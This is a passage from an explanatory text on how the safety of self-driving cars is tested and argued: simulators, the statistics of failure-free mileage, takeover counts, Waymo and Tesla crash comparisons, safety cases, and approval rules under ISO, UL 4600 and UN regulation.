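Developers can also weight scenarios by how often they occur and how much harm they could cause. Weighted or not, a coverage score measures only how much of the chosen list they have tested. If the list omitted the direction of travel, a score of 100% would not have revealed that ALVINN relied on a ditch on one side of the road.

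### Checking a simulator against a track

NVIDIA's PilotNet team found that its simulator scores could rise while its cars drove worse, so developers need to check simulators against real driving. Fremont and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using an automated car and a dummy pedestrian at a test site in California. They ran many simulations of a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, then repeated some of the safe and unsafe cases on the track.

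Of the track runs based on unsafe simulations, 62.5% were also unsafe, and of those based on safe simulations, 93.3% were safe. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which cases to try on the track. Its false alarms took up some of the team's time, but the 6.7% of runs that were unsafe after a safe simulation are more worrying, because a developer who relied on the simulator alone would have missed them. The researchers made only a small number of track runs, with one car and one type of scenario, so the percentages do not show how far simulators can be trusted in general.

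### Making rare events common

Even a perfect simulator would waste most of its time on uneventful driving. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to concentrate simulation on dangerous moments without distorting the estimated crash rate.

The method trains simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres much more often than real drivers do, then corrects for the difference. In an invented example, a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 encounters and the automated car crashes in 1% of them, so the true rate is one crash per million encounters. If testers make the cut-in happen in half of their simulations, 1,000 simulations will produce about five crashes. Because the testers made the cut-in 5,000 times more common, each crash counts as 0.0002 of a crash. Five times 0.0002, divided by 1,000, gives the correct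 rate of one in a million.

Feng and colleagues used recordings of ordinary driving to learn how often people make such manoeuvres. They then tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, while software added simulated traffic around it. Their method estimated the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic would have.

The correction works only if the original frequencies are right. If the cut-in really happens once in 1,000 encounters, the estimate in the example is ten times too low. If the recordings contain nothing like a particular danger, the simulated drivers may never create it.

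### Situations missing from the recordings

*The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (Koopman, 2018) raises the main objection to testing based on recorded data. It argues that developers may not be able to make a car safe enough by driving, waiting for failures and fixing each one. Whether they can depends on how many different kinds of surprise there are.

The table compares two hypothetical worlds. In both, a car at first meets a surprise once every 1,000 miles, and developers permanently fix each kind of surprise after seeing it once.

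| | Fewer kinds of surprise | More kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| How often each occurs | Once per million miles | Once per 100 million miles |
| Kinds still unseen after 5 million miles | About 7 (0.7%) | About 95,000 (95%) |

Early test results would look the same in both worlds. Finding and fixing problems removes nearly all of them in the first world, but in the second it hardly changes how often the car meets something new.

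Developers can try to invent situations that nobody has recorded. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. The simulator produces camera and lidar data for events that the company's cars may never have encountered, such as a tornado. This widens the range of tests, but developers have little real data to check the accuracy of such scenes against. Someone also has to think of the situation or build a program to find it.

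### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the car could not see the lights or stop arm from there. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

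The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. At least five happened after Waymo said it had changed its software. In one, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but the company refused, saying its updates had improved the cars' behaviour.

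Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December 2025, having already installed the corrected software by 17 November. Waymo said none of the incidents had caused an injury. But the district continued to report violations, including some in January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation.

Stopped school buses are common, so this is a poor example of a danger that recordings could not contain, although the details were more unusual. A test list might include a bus directly ahead with its stop arm in full view, but not one seen from a driveway with its signals hidden. A developer could then tick off "school bus" without having tested the Atlanta situation.

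Supporters of self-driving cars reply that a company can use its fleet to find such gaps and correct every car at once, while human drivers learn one at a time. This is a real advantage, but the company has to notice the mistake first. If a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, its records may look like those of an ordinary trip. In Austin, cameras on the school buses caught the violations.

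The correction also has to work. In December the district helped Waymo record the district's buses with lights flashing and stop arms out, but Wired reported in 2026 that violations continued. An official from the district's police said that 98% of people who receive one ticket for passing a school bus never receive another, and that Waymo's software did not seem to be learning in the same way. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because its fleet meets far more school buses than any one person does. A fairer one would compare each group's violations per stopped bus encountered.

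At least one of the January violations also involved a human mistake. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. A simulation that supplied the correct answer would have marked the test as passed.

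## What test miles and driverless miles can prove

Thorpe and Kanade wrote that in 1986 the Navlab completed its runs in Schenley Park "many tens of times" without leaving the road or hitting an obstacle. A simple calculation from a failure-free record like this gives an upper limit on the vehicle's true failure rate.

Suppose the van has the same chance p of failing on every run, and no run affects the next. The chance of completing n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that still fits the record reasonably well, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

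(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If "many tens" means 50 runs, the rule of three puts the limit at 3 ÷ 50, or 6% per run (5.8% without the approximation). A van that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the record. The true rate might be far lower, but 50 runs are too few to establish that. A commuter who made two trips a day in a car with a 6% failure rate would have a failure about every eight days. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 clean runs, and 0.1% takes 3,000.

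Counting each of the thousands of images the Navlab processed as a separate trial makes its record look better than it was. Neighbouring images showed much of the same pavement in the same light, so a program that had just succeeded on one was very likely to succeed on the next. With 3,000 images and no serious error, the limit would be 0.1% per image, but only if the images were independent.

### Fifty runs on one path

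Whole runs on a single path have the same problem. Suppose one road in ten has a feature that always makes the program fail, and the program drives every other road perfectly. A team that picks one road at random and drives it 50 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and driving it 5,000 times would not change that chance. A team that drives 50 different roads once each, also picked at random, has only a 0.5% chance of missing the difficult kind.

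Carnegie Mellon's team deliberately chose a hard path, which makes the record more impressive, but then spent months adjusting the program to suit that path. Repeated runs there could still expose intermittent faults, such as a computer that sometimes stops responding or a program that fails in certain light.

### No Hands Across America

In 1995 Dean Pomerleau, who had built ALVINN, and Todd Jochem, a doctoral student, took a later vehicle, a Pontiac minivan called Navlab 5, onto a much wider range of roads. According to Jalopnik, its computing equipment was portable and could run from the cigarette lighter. Pomerleau had replaced ALVINN with RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler), a steering program he wrote between January and about May that year.

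RALPH first converted part of the camera image into a view from above, assuming flat ground as the ALV's engineers had. It then worked out how the road curved and where the van was in its lane:

1. It guessed a curve and shifted each row of the image sideways to straighten it.
2. It added up the brightness in each column. With the right guess, anything that ran along the road formed a straight stripe, so the contrast between columns was sharpest.
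3. It compared this pattern of light and dark columns with one stored when the van was in the middle of the lane. The sideways shift that gave the best match was the van's distance from the centre.

In an invented example, a painted line appears in column 10 of the nearest row, column 11 of the next and column 14 of the furthest. Shifting the rows left by 0, 1 and 4 columns puts the whole line in column 10. If the stored pattern has the line in column 8, the van is two columns too far to the left.

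RALPH could steer without painted lane markings. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) lists lane markings, road edges, ruts, discoloured strips of lane and the position of the car ahead among the features it used. RALPH could also store a new pattern when the road's appearance changed, hence the "rapidly adapting" in its name.

Pomerleau and Jochem left Pittsburgh on 23 July 1995 and reached San Diego on the morning of 31 July. RALPH only steered, and it did so for about 2,800 of the 2,850 miles (4,500 of 4,590 km), or 98%. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!* states that the researchers worked the throttle and brake throughout. The trip therefore did not test whether a computer could keep a safe distance or stop for an obstacle.

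The researchers had to take the wheel on newly paved roads without lane markings, in low sun and in some shadows. The ALV team had listed low sun and shadows as difficult conditions eight years earlier. Fresh paving was probably hard for RALPH because it removed the lane lines and the ruts and stains left by traffic all at once.

The 98% figure doesn't show how often the researchers took over. If each takeover lasted a mile, there were about 50 of them, or one every 57 miles. If each lasted a tenth of a mile, there were about 500, or one every 6 miles. A percentage of distance also makes progress hard to see. In 2015 a car that the parts supplier Delphi had fitted with self-driving equipment drove itself for 99% of a 3,400-mile trip across the country. Delphi's car did much more of the work of driving than RALPH had, but after 20 years of work the percentage had risen only from 98% to 99%.

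Pomerleau and Jochem made the trip partly to collect data on unfamiliar roads. Pomerleau had been "fairly confident" that RALPH would work more than 90% of the time. Jochem recalled that by Las Vegas they had driven on five or six types of road, which made them very confident in the program. For predicting how RALPH would handle a new type of road, their useful sample size was closer to five or six than to the thousands of miles they drove.

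### Munich to Odense

In November 1995 Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich made its own long drive, partly in response to the American one. Its car, VaMP, was a Mercedes saloon that controlled its speed as well as its steering. Dyna-Vision's page *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* gives the results.

| | Navlab 5 | VaMP |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Pittsburgh to San Diego | Munich to Odense, Denmark |
| Distance | About 4,590 km | More than 1,600 km |
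| The computer controlled | Steering | Steering and speed |
| People in the car | Worked the throttle and brake, and steered for about 2% of the distance | Started lane changes, and watched for distant obstacles at top speed |

VaMP usually drove at 80 to 130 km/h, reached 180 km/h on an empty stretch of autobahn, and seldom strayed more than 20 centimetres from the middle of its lane. It drove more than 100 km without a takeover five times, and its longest such run was about 160 km. These distances describe reliability better than the percentage of distance driven autonomously, because they show how far the system could go before someone had to help.

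The car changed lanes more than 400 times, but its cameras did not cover the road behind it, so the safety driver decided when to start each change. At 180 km/h, the car would have needed about 180 metres to stop, even with hard braking and no delay. Its cameras could not reliably detect an obstacle that far away, so the safety driver had to watch for them. A count of takeovers would not include either of these tasks.

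Dickmanns's group drew six lessons from the trip. Several were about better cameras, including colour ones to pick out the yellow lines at roadworks. Mainly, the group concluded that the next system should check the quality of its own results and detect errors at every stage, from finding edges to choosing a manoeuvre.

### The 275 million miles

Crashes that kill someone are much rarer than steering errors, so measuring them takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, worked out how much. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet was no worse, by the rule of three, the fleet would have to drive:

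3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

The fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would have to be based on nearly 100 deaths.

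The calculation treats every mile as an independent trial with the same small risk. This would be roughly true if the fleet drove a representative mix of roads and its software never changed. But developers change the software many times over 275 million miles, and they start on roads they expect the cars to handle. The human rate is also a national average that includes rural roads, old cars and drunk drivers, so a fleet of city taxis might need a different comparison.

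RAND's result shows that a developer cannot prove a new system safe from fatal crashes through road testing alone before release. Road testing is still useful, but the developer also needs other evidence.

### Why takeovers are a poor measure

With so few crashes to count, developers and regulators have often counted takeovers by the safety operator, which California calls disengagements. Takeovers are common enough to give a statistically precise rate, but that rate depends on the operator's behaviour as well as the car's.

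After a successful takeover, testers can't observe whether the car would have hit something or corrected itself a moment later. Waymo has tried to find out by simulating what would have happened without the takeover, so the result depends on the simulator.

Operators also follow different rules. A company that tells them to take over at the first doubt will report more takeovers than one that tells them to wait, even though its tests are probably safer. Apple's report to California for 2018 gave an average of about one takeover per mile. From July of that year, Apple counted only what it called important disengagements, and its cars averaged about 2,000 miles between those. Most of the apparent improvement came from the new definition. The choice of roads also affects the count. NVIDIA's figure of 500 km between takeovers left out places where highways split or merge.

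The crash rate can even rise while the takeover rate falls, if people watch less carefully as the car improves. The table uses invented numbers.

| | Early software | Later software |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 1 per 100 miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| Errors the operator fails to catch | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Crashes | 1 per million miles | 1 per 500,000 miles |

The later software makes a hundredth as many dangerous errors, and the company reports about a hundredth as many takeovers, but the cars crash twice as often during testing.

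### How well people keep watch

Psychologists have studied fading attention since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss signals late in their shifts. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and to respond to its occasional double steps. They missed about a sixth of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second.

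Supervising an automated car can be nearly as dull as watching a dial. IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising driver assistance can weaken people's attention, and that many drivers trust these systems too much.

Keeping drivers' eyes on the road doesn't ensure that they will intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object. They seem to have expected the car to avoid it, even though they had received instructions about the system's limits and reminders had kept their hands on the wheel.

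These participants were not trained test operators, who may do better. Still, the result suggests that monitoring operators' attention after the Tempe crash could help Uber only so much, because a camera can check where someone is looking but not whether they are ready to act.

### Waymo's crash record

Cars without a safety operator avoid this difficulty, because nobody is there to prevent a crash. Waymo has published the largest such record, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

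Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, using police crash records and official estimates of distance driven. It excludes freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and counts every crash regardless of fault. The method follows earlier journal papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

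| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts here are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human rate is exact. This assumption has little effect because the human figures are based on billions of miles. The intervals account only for chance, and the human rate may be the wrong one to use.

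The reduction varies greatly with the type of crash. At intersections, average drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes, and Waymo had 15. In rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88. A driver can usually avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over being hit from behind.

In three cities, Waymo's cars had no crash that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo reports all three results as a 100% reduction, but under the rule of three, the upper limit on the true crash rate differs between the cities because the cars drove a different number of miles in each.

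| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected from average drivers | Upper limit for Waymo, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence of an improvement. The Atlanta record is compatible with a fleet worse than human drivers, since average drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash. Austin is borderline. The rule of three gives an upper limit just below the human rate, but Waymo's stricter two-sided interval uses 3.7 instead of 3, which raises the limit to just above the human rate.

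The Atlanta figure was even weaker in June, when Waymo first included the city. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a typical driver would have had roughly 1.2 such crashes there and that its cars had none. At that rate, a typical driver would have a 30% chance of having none.

### A count by the insurers' institute

IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar overall result in *Rise of the machines*, which studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Their main problem was that robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report even real crashes. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human count of injury crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues lowered the robotaxi count.

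The three researchers removed duplicate reports, then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736 incidents. All three judged from the written descriptions whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and at least two had to agree. They accepted 159 cases, including those they marked "maybe". Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

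Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer crashes per mile, or a ratio of 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio is 0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32.

The researchers call their judgements subjective, and the crash descriptions often lacked detail. But mistakes would have to be very common to overturn the result. Human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over the same distance. Waymo would reach that number only if the researchers were wrong to leave out 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they excluded, or nearly half.

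Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that this gap may reflect differences in which crashes are reported to the police. The injury figures support that explanation. People are more likely to report crashes with injuries, and Waymo's rate for those was 76% lower in San Francisco, close to its 81% in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

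Teoh and colleagues also separated rear-end crashes by whether the car hit the vehicle ahead or was hit from behind. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, though the interval for that estimate just includes no difference.

The study is independent in its method but not in all its data, because only Waymo knows how far its cars have driven.

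### Are average drivers the right comparison?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA calls the human safety bar "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not by itself make a car safe.

Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, including the drunk and distracted drivers on them. It adds that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The comparison with recent models is slightly tougher, though people in new cars can be drunk or distracted too.

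A stricter benchmark would narrow Waymo's lead but not remove it. Waymo had three serious crashes in 271 million miles. If careful drivers had serious crashes at half the average rate, they would have had about 29 over the same distance. The choice of benchmark matters more when a company's lead is small.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no passengers who could be hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's miles in the state are now driven without a passenger. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved a possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. If crashes of empty cars had involved possible injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and Waymo's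 rate would have been about 66% below the human one instead of 75%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

### Roads, reports and software versions

Waymo's cars drive a different mix of roads from human drivers. About 48% of their crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% for human drivers. Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood corrects for part of this difference, but it cannot adjust for the time of day. This may make Waymo's record look worse, since 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

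Weighting cannot make up for conditions missing from the record. None of the five cities gets much snow. The published comparison also excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence on the concern about construction zones that led California to order Waymo off freeways in November. Analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in new cities or for other companies.

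Crash rates also depend on which crashes are counted. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, so if one of its cars stopped abruptly and two others collided while avoiding it, the collision would not appear. Waymo defends the rule on the grounds that police records also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. For the most serious category, it needs a police report and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get one. With only three serious crashes in the total, a few missing reports would noticeably change the rate. Crash rates also leave out incidents that cause no crash, such as blocking an ambulance or illegally passing a school bus.

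The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so fast, and that researchers routinely pool different versions of safety technology. The pooled data can show whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but cannot rule out that a recent update made the cars less safe.

Waymo's fleet is now large enough to check some of this directly. It drives more than 4 million miles a week, and average drivers would have a serious crash about every 5 million miles. By the rule of three, a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than average drivers, which would take the fleet about three and a half weeks. That is quick by RAND's standards, but passengers and pedestrians would be part of the test during those weeks.

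### Too few miles for fatal crashes

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its 271.3 million miles are nearly the 275 million that RAND calculated, but RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths. Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by the end of 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car. Neither crash suggests a driving error by Waymo, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count both.

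The number of miles needed depends heavily on the benchmark. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice the rate RAND used, partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver. With this benchmark, the rule of three requires about 136 million miles without a fatal crash instead of 275 million.

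Waymo had no fatal crashes in the IIHS study, but average drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over 50 million miles, and would have a one in three chance of having none. The lack of fatal crashes is therefore very weak evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The fall in serious injuries is better evidence, since fatal crashes and serious-injury crashes have many of the same causes. That evidence would be misleading only if the cars had a rare fault that was unusually deadly.

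### What Tesla's figures allow

In June 2025, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in cars with a human safety monitor. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) takes its count from the company's reports to NHTSA. Tesla does not regularly publish how many miles these cars drive, so outsiders have had to estimate it.

EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) estimates that the robotaxis had driven 800,000 miles, with one crash every 57,000 miles. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), Tesla's results for the end of 2025 indicated roughly 700,000 paid miles through November, and the estimate extends that trend to mid-January. TechSpot had used only about 500,000 miles for July to November, with nine crashes, or one every 55,000 miles. Using 700,000 miles instead gives one crash every 78,000 miles.

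Chance also makes the crash rate uncertain. Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000 miles.

The human crash rate is just as uncertain. EVXL calculates that Tesla's robotaxis crash about four times as often as people do if people have a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which is Tesla's own benchmark, and nearly nine times as often if they have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. The second comparison makes an error that Waymo warns against in its notes on method. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the average vehicle is in a crash more often than once every 500,000 miles. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, or one every 300,000 miles. Using that figure lowers the ratio from nearly nine to about five, and allowing for crashes that people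 never report would lower it further.

Waymo's reports are a closer comparison because they come from the same federal reporting system. In the IIHS sample, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes of any severity in 50 million miles, or one every 134,000 miles. The rules at the time required companies to report lighter contacts than Tesla has had to report, which should have raised Waymo's count. The comparison does not favour Tesla, although the cities and years differ and the IIHS researchers had already removed some incidents.

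Tesla's monitors make the figures even harder to interpret. In March, independent trackers who had reverse-engineered Tesla's ride-hailing app put its Austin fleet at about 35 cars. Nearly all had a monitor with a finger on a kill switch, according to Electrek (2026), which argues that the cars would have crashed more often without one. That is likely, but nobody outside Tesla can say how much more often. Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, reports in *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* that the company has since expanded its monitor-free service to Dallas and Houston. Basenor also reports that Tesla has released the descriptions of 17 crashes that it had withheld as confidential business information.

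Those descriptions can help researchers judge how serious each crash was. To calculate a crash rate for the driverless cars, they would also need to know how many miles were driven with a monitor and how many without. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by choice, and no national rule requires Tesla to do the same.

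## Safety cases and approval rules

Crash records, simulations and track tests each provide part of the evidence that a vehicle is safe. A safety case combines them into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has four parts:

- a claim, such as "this car can carry passengers around central Phoenix without a driver"
- an argument that divides the claim into smaller ones and explains why those are enough
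- evidence for each smaller claim
- the conditions under which the claim holds, such as the roads, speeds, weather, supervision and software version

The nuclear, railway and offshore oil industries used safety cases long before carmakers did. The Navlab papers describe the van in enough detail to attempt a safety case for it.

### A safety case for the Navlab

The main claim is that in 1986 the Navlab was safe to drive its path in Schenley Park at 10 cm/s with researchers aboard. To hurt someone, the van would have to steer wrongly or fail to detect a person, and the researchers would have to fail to stop it in time. This suggests four smaller claims.

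| Claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The van stays on the path | Many tens of runs without leaving it | One path, in one autumn and winter |
| It stops for people and obstacles | It detected obstacles by laser and waited for joggers | The smoothed path could still cut into an obstacle |
| It stops if the software fails | Every planned path ended in a stop | A wrong path does not trigger a stop |
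| A person can stop it in time | A light touch on the brake pedal restored manual control | Someone had to stay alert for almost three hours per kilometre |

The last claim matters most. Fifty clean runs would be weak evidence that the software was safe, since they would rule out only failure rates above about 6% per run. The van moved so slowly that it would travel only 30 centimetres if the driver took 3 seconds to notice a problem and brake, which gave the driver time to correct almost any mistake.

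The van could still hurt someone at low speed. At 10 cm/s, the 5.4-tonne van had about 27 joules of kinetic energy, as much as a 2.7-kilogram weight that has fallen one metre. A bump would probably have done little damage, but the engine could have kept pushing, and a person caught under a wheel or against a tree could have been badly hurt. The safety case therefore has to rely on the driver as well as the low speed.

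Changing the conditions removes the support for some claims and leaves others intact.

| Change | What still holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Speed rises to 20 mph (32 km/h) | The driver can still override the steering | The van travels 27 metres in the driver's 3 seconds, and 89 metres while the vision program processes one image |
| The van drives a different road | The planned stop and manual takeover | The record of staying on the path |
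| The researchers get out | The planned stop | Nobody can correct a wrong path or a missed obstacle |
| The team installs new vision software | Manual takeover | The old runs no longer show how well the van steers |

Removing the researchers would weaken the safety case most, even though the van would drive the same way. Uber's test programme in Tempe also relied on an operator to correct the software, and its safety argument failed when the operator stopped watching.

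A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who tries to find its flaws.

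### Faults, limitations and the whole argument

Three standards guide most safety cases for automated cars. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, such as a broken sensor or a steering motor that jams. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), for how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (up to 4), and for how hard it would be for people to avoid that harm (up to 3). A table converts the ratings into a level from A to D, which determines how strict the design and testing must be. If none of the ratings is zero, the level depends only on their sum: 7 is level A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Hazards with lower totals need only normal quality control.

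If the steering failed on the Navlab in the park, reasonable ratings might be 1, 4 and 1, a total of 6, so no special level would apply. For a driverless taxi at 90 km/h, they would be 3, 4 and 3, a total of 10, which gives level D. Two of the four extra points come from having no driver to take control.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken. The ALV's engineers listed several: dirt, low sun, shadows and tarmac patches. In low sun, the camera worked and the program ran as written, but the vehicle could not find the road. ISO 21448 calls such a limitation a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition.

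The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazards by improving the system or restricting where it drives, then test to find hazards they don't know about. This testing has no natural end. Finding fewer new hazards is encouraging, but it may only mean that the tests have become repetitive.

US regulators now use the same vocabulary. In its July 2026 letter about driverless cars obstructing first responders, NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case (Holland & Knight, 2026). The distinction matters because developers can treat an edge case as bad luck but need to change the design to fix an insufficiency.

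UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, led the drafting. The standard lists many topics that a developer must either address or justify leaving out, including maintenance, remote staff and the behaviour of other road users. A model that follows IEEE 2846 could supply part of the evidence on other road users' behaviour. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. A company could follow it and still choose a safety target that others think is too low.

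Developers following the standard should also keep checking the argument after release, using measurements called safety performance indicators. If a safety case relies on a car almost never passing a stopped school bus, the company should count how often it does. Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so researchers are looking for measurements that predict them. A European Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, tested indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the data came from human drivers, and an automated car may have different warning signs.

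### How authorities decide

Authorities differ mainly in whether someone outside the company has to accept its evidence before the public shares the road with its cars.

| Authority | Who judges the evidence | When | What companies must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries applying the UN regulation | A national approval authority | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | Performance in service and significant safety events |
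| Great Britain | The Secretary of State for Transport | Before authorisation, with monitoring afterwards | Safety information that ministers require under the 2024 Act |
| US federal government | The manufacturer, then NHTSA if problems appear | Mostly after deployment | Crashes above set thresholds |
| California | The state's DMV, plus the Public Utilities Commission for passenger services | Before each stage, with power to impose limits later | Collisions and miles driven |

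On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving, now UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and that they recognise one another's approvals. The European Union, Japan and South Korea use this system. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to make it law.

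Both require a safety case and an audited safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible.

The official session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Relying less on fixed tests is an advantage because a company can tune a car to pass them, much as Martin Marietta could tune the ALV to its track. But two authorities could reach different decisions on the same evidence. Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a lenient authority could let a weak system into many markets.

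Officials are still working out the details of the approval rules. In October 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching instructions for assessors. Japan proposed studying whether end-to-end systems need separate rules, because investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash.

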